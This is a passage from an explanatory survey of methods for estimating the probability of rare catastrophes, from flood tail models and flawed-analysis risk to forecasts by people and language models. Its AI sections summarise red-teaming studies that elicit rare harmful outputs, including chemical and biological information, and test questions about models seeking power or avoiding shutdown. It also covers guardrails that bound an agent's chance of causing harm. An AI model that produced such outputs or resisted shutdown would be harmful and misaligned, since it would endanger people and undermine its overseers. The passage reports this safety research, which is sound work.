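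| Level, in scale units above the location | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100-year | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000-year | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| 10,000-year | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |

Suppose the location is 3 metres and the scale is half a metre. The three 10-year levels lie between 3.9 and 4.4 metres, so a few decades of measurements may not be enough to tell the shapes apart. But the 10,000-year levels are 5.1 metres for c = −0.2, 7.6 metres for c = 0 and 16.3 metres for c = 0.2. If a town assumes c = 0 and builds a wall 7.6 metres high, but the true shape is 0.2, the river will overtop the wall about once every 190 years on average. With c = −0.2, levels above 5.5 metres have probability zero.

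Even this small class leaves a lot of room for error, because the shape has little effect on the levels people have seen but a large effect on those they need to forecast. But the method can assign a probability to a flood higher than any on record, which a compressor with a fixed range of values cannot do.

The class excludes every regularity that depends on the order of events. Shuffling the years in the record would not change the fitted distribution, so floods every 12 years look no different from floods on random dates with the same average frequency. The class also excludes distributions whose largest events come from a separate mechanism that the smaller ones don't reveal.

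### Dragon kings

In many systems, the sizes of events approximately follow a power law. *Dragon-Kings* (2012) describes the usual interpretation, that a catastrophe is a small event that did not stop growing. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some of the largest events instead have their own causes, often because the system has reached a tipping point. He calls these events *dragon kings* and finds examples in city sizes, the sounds that materials emit as they fail, turbulence, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes.

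*New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that the largest *drawdowns*, or runs of financial losses, lie far above the curve fitted to 99% of drawdowns. These losses really happened. Discarding them as data errors, as statisticians often do with outliers, and fitting a tail model only to the other 99% would make such losses seem much less likely than they are.

Suppose event sizes follow a power law, so that an event exceeds any size x above 1 with probability 1/x². About one event in a million exceeds size 1,000. Now suppose a second mechanism, such as the collapse of a dam upstream, produces an event above that size once in every 10,000 events. The true probability of exceeding size 1,000 is then about 100 times higher than the power law gives. A record of 10,000 events has a 37% chance of containing none from the second mechanism, so finding none in a record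 that long is weak evidence against the mechanism.

A single event above size 1,000 is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In a record of 10,000 events, the power law alone would produce one about 1% of the time, and both mechanisms together would produce one about 64% of the time, which favours the second mechanism by a factor of about 64. However, a researcher who examines 100 such records can expect to find about one apparent dragon king even if none has a second mechanism.

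*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) raises the related objection that dragon kings are hard to distinguish from ordinary large events. It describes evidence for dragon kings in many phenomena but considers that evidence inconclusive in several cases. Forecasters therefore often cannot tell from the data whether to add a second mechanism, but this does not make it safe to assume that there are no dragon kings.

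Sornette also claims that dragon kings can be predictable, because a system may show warning signs as it approaches a tipping point. He discusses using *log-periodic* patterns, oscillations that speed up as the critical moment approaches, to predict material failure and the end of financial bubbles. For example, peaks might occur 64, 32, 16 and 8 days before a failure. If such patterns are reliable, a model fitted only to the sizes of events discards useful information. But a list of successful examples is weak evidence that the patterns are reliable unless it also includes the false alarms.

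### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers can run a language model billions of times, so they can test estimates of its rare behaviour against something close to the true probability. They can't check river forecasts this way because they can't rerun a river for 10,000 years.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs according to fixed rules and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, as measured from about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

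One approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the new sampling procedure, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if the event happens in 20% of the new samples and these occurrences have an average weight of 1/200,000, its estimated probability is 1 in a million.

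The other approach extrapolated from the model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs. In the better of two versions, Wu and Hilton split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent, so that they could combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler version, which fitted a bell curve, did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

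Importance sampling was the most accurate approach overall, but it works only if someone can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability of getting it.

Wu and Hilton's scoring method penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits a study of hazards. The penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating the chance of a real disaster would have no known probabilities to use for this adjustment. The test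 also covers only single tokens, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long outputs or actions.

### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to estimate some of the risks that such a small test can miss. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's response shows a given behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They use the highest values from the test to forecast the highest value in a larger set of queries.

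They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). If the highest scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = u − vψ

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit u and v to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives (u + ln n)/v.

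Suppose that 1% of the test queries have an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and 0.1% have one above 1 in 10,000. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds again.

| Share of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability exceeded |
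|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A user who finds the worst of 100,000 queries would have a 1.7% chance of obtaining the behaviour on each attempt, even if it never appeared in the test of 1,000 queries.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and measured the probability that a model would answer each query with specific harmful information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline was a *log-normal* model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

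The method's average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for the baseline. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Larger tests reduced the error. For forecasts about 10,000 queries, the average error fell from a factor of about 140 with a 100-query test to about 19 with a 1,000-query test.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 orders cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

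The method did better at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, compared with 2,000 or more for the baseline. When it used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

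A further experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test had shown a probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the gap was smaller, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

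Choosing a Gumbel tail means assuming that c = 0. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and suggest that future work could test how well each type of tail fits. The tested forecasts also reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the data. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to reach six orders of magnitude, and an error in the shape of the tail would grow with the distance.

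They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their queries to the model's responses or when users find new applications for the model.

### Successors in 2026

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a single query. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered model. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful response.

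Their data also show that checking a single response per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This is a weak check for the rarest cases, because a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples. A kind of harm that the altered model seldom produces could also go unnoticed. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones. They report that extreme value theory, applied to estimates for many queries, can predict the average and worst-case harm on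 new ones.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the responses. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and then varies these prompts while requiring the responses to stay at least as extreme. Repeating this produces increasingly rare behaviour. The estimated probability of the final event is the product of the shares that passed each stage. For example, if 10% pass each of three stages and 20% of the last group reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

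Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with published weights for excessively long and repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length alone. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of a behaviour. The results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, which they constructed from another language model's vocabulary. They caution that the probabilities can be used for controlled comparisons between models, but not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

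This procedure suits excessive length because a response can be somewhat too long without being extremely long. It may miss a failure that one unusual phrase triggers if similar prompts don't produce a milder version, because the early stages would not favor those prompts.

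## Hypotheses nobody has listed and errors in the model

A tail model fitted to past floods does not account for the collapse of an upstream dam unless someone has thought to include it. Human forecasters and risk analysts usually compare only a few hypotheses. They can set aside some probability for hypotheses they haven't listed, but then they have to decide how much, and what to forecast if none of the listed hypotheses is true.

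### The catch-all hypothesis

Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step for adding hypotheses, so any hypothesis missing from the original list keeps a weight of zero. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is right. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this suggestion into *open-minded Bayesianism*, in which a new hypothesis can take its starting weight from the catch-all.

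In their example, a food inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen follows the safety rules and 20% if it breaks them. All five dishes she orders test positive, which favours rule-breaking over compliance by 3.2 million to one. But even a kitchen that breaks the rules would produce this result only 0.03% of the time. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and every test comes out positive.

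Suppose she had given the first two hypotheses 45% each and the catch-all 10%. She now moves 1 percentage point from the catch-all to the contaminated-strips hypothesis and multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability of five positive tests under that hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of five positives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen follows the rules | 45% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000000000045 |
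| Kitchen breaks the rules | 45% | 0.00032 | 0.000144 |
| Strips are contaminated | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Catch-all | 9% | x (unknown) | 0.09x |

Contaminated strips are now 69 times as probable as a kitchen that breaks the rules, whatever the value of x. But the probability of contaminated strips is their product, 0.01, divided by the sum of all four products. This gives 98.6% if x is 0 and 10% if x is 1.

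The inspector cannot calculate x, because the catch-all consists of every hypothesis that nobody has proposed. Some of these would make a positive result on the next test certain, and others would rule it out. She could average their forecasts only by giving each hypothesis a weight, which would put it on the list. The catch-all therefore has a weight but gives no forecast. If that weight is 9% and the listed hypotheses give a disaster a chance of 1 in a million, the total chance could be anywhere from about 1 in a million to 9%.

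Shimony recommended giving the catch-all no numerical weight. In the *vocal* version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, its weight and forecasts remain symbols in every formula. De Heide (2021) objects in *Bayesian learning* that it is unclear what such symbols mean. If the catch-all's weight has no definite value, nothing limits how much a new hypothesis can take from it. The philosopher John Earman raised a different problem in 1992, which arises when the weight does have a definite value. Each new theory is "shaven off" what remains of the catch-all, so later theories have to start with smaller and smaller weights, however good they are.

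The *silent* version leaves the catch-all out of the calculation and makes every probability conditional on the current list. When the forecaster adds a new hypothesis, they choose its current weight p directly and multiply all the other weights by 1 − p. If the inspector gives the hypothesis of contaminated strips a weight of 90%, the hypothesis that the kitchen breaks the rules falls from almost 100% to 10% but remains 3.2 million times as probable as its old rival. This version is easy to calculate, but it doesn't give the probability that the list contains the truth.

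### When new hypotheses fit the past too well

Adding hypotheses can also remove the guarantee that a mixture will converge on the truth. De Heide shows that a forecaster who uses any of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions may fail to converge on the true hypothesis even after adding it to the list. This can happen if the forecaster endlessly adds new hypotheses that fit the old data but then predict badly.

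Suppose floods have an independent 1% chance each day, and a record of 1,000 days contains ten floods. The true hypothesis gives that exact record a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Someone then proposes the hypothesis "floods on exactly those ten dates, and another one tomorrow", which gives the record a probability of 1. Even with a prior weight of 1 in a million, this hypothesis ends up with almost all the posterior weight, so the forecast for tomorrow is close to 100%. If no flood comes, someone can propose the same thing for the day after. Open-minded Bayesianism doesn't penalize such a hypothesis for its complexity, whereas the universal prior would give it a tiny starting weight because listing the dates takes about 80 bits.

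De Heide's remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the forecaster did. Only new observations can then raise or lower its weight. The drawback is that the inspector's five tests no longer count in favour of contaminated strips. If that hypothesis starts with 1% of the listed weight, she needs three more positive tests before it outweighs the hypothesis of a rule-breaking kitchen.

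De Heide does not address when to look for new hypotheses or where to find them, and neither do Wenmackers and Romeijn. *Just-in-time Bayesianism* recommends looking when the existing hypotheses predict badly, which is too late if their first bad prediction is about the disaster itself.

### The chance of a new kind of event

It is easier to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the record. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of events on record and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

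chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

Suppose a country has recorded 20 disasters in 40 years.

| Kind of disaster | Number |
|---|---|
| River flood | 7 |
| Storm | 5 |
| Wildfire | 4 |
| Earthquake | 1 |
| Dam failure | 1 |
| Chemical explosion | 1 |
| Epidemic | 1 |

Four kinds have occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next disaster is of a new kind is about 4/20, or 20%. Disasters happen once every two years on average, so a new kind should appear about once every ten years.

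Each of the four one-offs would have surprised someone who knew only the other 19 disasters on the list, because none of those 19 is of the same kind. The other 16 disasters each share a kind with at least one other on the list, so the share of surprises is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

The same reasoning gives a short proof. Let pᵢ be the probability that a disaster is of kind i. The probability that this kind occurs exactly once among N disasters is N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives the expected value of the estimate:

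E[N₁/N] = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the probability that the Nth disaster is of kind i and none of the earlier ones was. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the chance that the Nth disaster is of a new kind, however many kinds there are and however common each one is.

The proof assumes that disasters are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although it is enough that every order of the same events is equally probable. This assumption fails if a new technology makes new kinds of accident possible, or if an attacker looks for a method that nobody has used. It also fails if the record systematically leaves out some kinds of disaster. For example, a disaster that would have wiped out the country and its archives cannot appear in the record as a one-off.

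The result also depends on how people sort the events. If dam failures and chemical explosions both count as industrial accidents, only two one-offs remain and the estimate falls to 10%. If the seven floods were on different rivers and each river counts as a separate kind of event, there are 11 one-offs and the estimate rises to 55%. With no one-offs, the estimate is zero, which brings back the zero-frequency problem.

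A Good–Turing estimate gives a single probability for all unseen kinds of disaster together. It does not divide the 20% between, say, a volcanic eruption and a solar storm, so estimating the probability of either one still requires a prior. It also does not indicate how severe a new kind of disaster would be.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Some risk analyses report probabilities far smaller than any frequency that people could observe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is conditional on the analysis being sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then

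P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction matters only for very low estimates. If the reported risk were 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would hardly change the total.

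A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases when they give drugs, even though patients' lives can depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

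Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A calculation error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. An analysis that allows only for uncertainty in its parameters does not account for any of these errors.

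### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to claims that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One concern was *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put this risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument has about 30 steps, so if each has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

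A flaw in the safety case came to light after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that natural high-energy collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such disasters were common. They corrected for the effect and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the first analysis had found.

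The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments, so that if one failed, a later one would still apply. Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate immediately. A stable one would be dangerous only if it could also shed its electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. If it did, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe.

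Having several arguments for a conclusion reduces the risk of error only to the extent that they fail independently. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if one flaw in ten is in a theory that both arguments use, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000.

The published analysis gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even if the arguments had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the total probability of disaster could be that low only if the probability given a flaw were below about 10⁻³⁶. No one has evidence about flawed arguments that could support such a number.

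Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Since 6.5 billion people were alive then, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and asked for further analysis by people from several disciplines.

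### Is the second term guesswork?

One objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what it is. If the reported risk is 1 in a billion and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total risk depends almost entirely on the value guessed for P(X|not A), unless that value is very small.

| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Total risk |
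|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Like the catch-all, the hypothesis "the analysis is flawed" gives no forecast for the catastrophe, because a flaw could take any form. Ord and colleagues' argument therefore shows that anyone who quotes 1 in a billion needs a reason to think the risk would be almost as low if the analysis were wrong. It does not show that the risk is 1 in a million.

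For some hazards, historical failure rates can be used to estimate the risk if an analysis is flawed. Suppose an engineering analysis puts a dam's yearly chance of failure at 1 in a billion, but comparable dams have failed at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, one can use the historical rate for that case, which gives a total yearly chance of about 1 in 10 million. A new kind of physics experiment has no such history, so its risk can't be estimated this way.

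A critic might object that a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when the reported risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Their argument may also contain a mistake. But even if there is a 90% chance that it does and the reported 10⁻⁹ is correct, the remaining 10% chance that their argument is sound raises the total risk to about 10⁻⁷.

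### Human forecasts of unlikely events

Forecasters who use judgement instead of a formal model can allow for possibilities they cannot describe precisely. We can check whether their low probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

Checking whether a forecaster underestimates the chance of rare events takes many questions. If the events a forecaster calls 1 in 1,000 really have a 1% chance, there is still a 5% chance that none of them happens in 300 independent questions. For forecasts of 1 in a million, ruling out a tenfold underestimate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 independent questions without an event.

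In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

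The forecasters' largest surprise was about AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI systems did so that month, which gives log losses of 5.4 bits for superforecasters and 3.5 for experts. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. These results suggest that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but four related questions cannot show whether their low probabilities are generally too low.

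Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The 38 questions are too few to show much about such events. Even if all 38 had been about events with a 5% chance, there would have been a 14% chance that none happened, so a forecaster who said 0% every time could have got a perfect score. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm.

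Prediction markets provide far more data. On the American exchange Kalshi, a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so people often read a price of 5 cents as a 5% probability. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed more than 300,000 contracts and found a *favourite–longshot bias*, in which people pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes. Contracts priced below 10 cents won far less often than needed to break even, and buyers' average losses were very large.

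Low market prices therefore tend to overstate the chance of an event, whereas the superforecasters had understated the chance of rapid AI progress, and no single correction would fix both errors. Several contracts can also depend on the same event, so the number of independent outcomes is smaller than 300,000. A market that trades in whole cents cannot quote any probability between 0 and 1%, where most forecasts of catastrophe lie.

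### Forecasts by language models

Most tests of language models report scores averaged over all questions. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports Brier scores of 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, as of October 2025. A program based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 round of a public forecasting contest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different set of questions, made up of 300 from Kalshi. Superforecasters did not answer these questions, but the paper says they typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar ones and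 are much better calibrated.

None of these averages shows how well a model forecasts unlikely events. If an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000, forecasting 1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.00008. The gap of 0.02 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters is about 250 times larger, so a model could make this tenfold error on every rare event with little effect on its average score.

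*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as cases in an epidemic. Each model gave five percentiles, including a 90th, which the true value should exceed one time in ten, and was scored on the whole range. On 1,339 seasonal measles records from American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, the more capable of the 29 models did better two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

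The more capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth. In most seasons the growth ended sooner, so those estimates were much too high. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but in simulated series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall it was +0.61. Identifying the risk of a reversal did not always help. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

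In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes/no questions about the future but worse at forecasting the full range of possible values at the longest horizon. Scores on the yes/no questions did not show this decline. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the tails as well.

These errors mostly exaggerate danger. The high estimates fitted the severe measles seasons better, so a health agency that used them might get more false alarms instead of missing the worst outbreaks. The study did not test the probabilities that models give to a named rare event, so it is unclear whether they would overestimate those too.

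### Eliciting forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts of events such as human extinction are harder to check, since nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast. Even ordinary long-range forecasts take decades to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions from 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and some of their outcomes were not known until 2022.

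The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most and least accurate forecasters did not consistently disagree about the risk, so trusting the most accurate ones would not settle how large it is.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in a forecasting tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

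The organisers also used *intersubjective accuracy*, which measures how well people predict each other's forecasts. This can reward careful thought before the outcome is known. But because it measures agreement, a forecaster who sees that everyone else is mistaken about a danger gains nothing by correcting the mistake.

The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member wrote that the team had been surprised by how much the public's answers depended on whether people were asked for odds or a probability. The staff member thought this affected the tournament less, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

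In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reported on a workshop where participants discussed who should supply the numbers for models of AI risk. Few experts know both AI and the relevant danger, and consulting them is expensive. The participants considered superforecasters as a partial substitute, but it is still unknown whether superforecasters can estimate how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

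Another option was to have language models play the part of experts in a structured process like those used with people. The workshop report calls it promising that some simulated estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. But a strong correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because it would be just as strong if every simulated estimate were ten times too high.

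## Bounding the chance of harm with a posterior over hypotheses

Someone deciding whether to permit an action can do without the best estimate of its risk if an upper bound on that risk is below the acceptable level. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different hypotheses, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest risk that any member forecasts is at least as high as the true risk, whereas a majority vote may overrule the member who is right. It is hard to decide who belongs on the committee, because for almost any action, one can invent a hypothesis under which it ends in disaster. The proposals below admit hypotheses according to their *posterior* weight, which is their weight after updating on the data.

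### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that acts to collect rewards. Its hypotheses are world models, which give probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent ranks these models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. If β is 95% and the weights are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it keeps the first three. It then gives each policy a *pessimistic value*, which is the lowest expected reward under any of the models it kept, and prefers the policy with the highest value.

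An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the expected reward of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this expected reward exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its best pessimistic value is zero.

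The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent opening a dam's floodgates. Let μ be the true world model, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. (True rewards are always above zero, so nothing could be worse.) If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

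Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. The chance that the weight of the true model μ ever drops below a fraction δ of its prior value is at most δ. So if β is close enough to 1, μ_E probably stays in the set. While it is there, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent picks another action or defers.

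Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognise E when it happens. But the mentor must be someone who would not cause E, and the agent must be extremely pessimistic. Suppose μ has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the clause about E takes 20 more bits. Then w(μ_E) is about 1 in a billion, and keeping the agent's chance of causing E below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter point out that μ could start with far more weight if the mentor first acted alone for a long time. This would remove the factor of 1,000 but not the factor of about a million from the 20 bits, because a record without E cannot change the ratio between the weights of μ and μ_E.

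The theorem also applies to welcome events. If the set contains μ_E for a catastrophe, it also contains the corresponding models for harmless novelties that are equally easy to describe, and the agent leaves those novelties to the mentor too. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of deferring tends to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes. The agent can also do better than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

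### Bounds for a single action

Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that one proposed action causes harm. A *guardrail*, a program that checks actions before an AI system carries them out, can then reject the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

Their first bound is for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The hypotheses must all predict different distributions, and the true one must have positive prior weight. Its posterior weight then approaches 1 with probability one. To get the bound, we select the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Let w and h be its weight and harm probability, and w* and h* those of the true hypothesis. Once the true hypothesis has the highest weight,

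w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*

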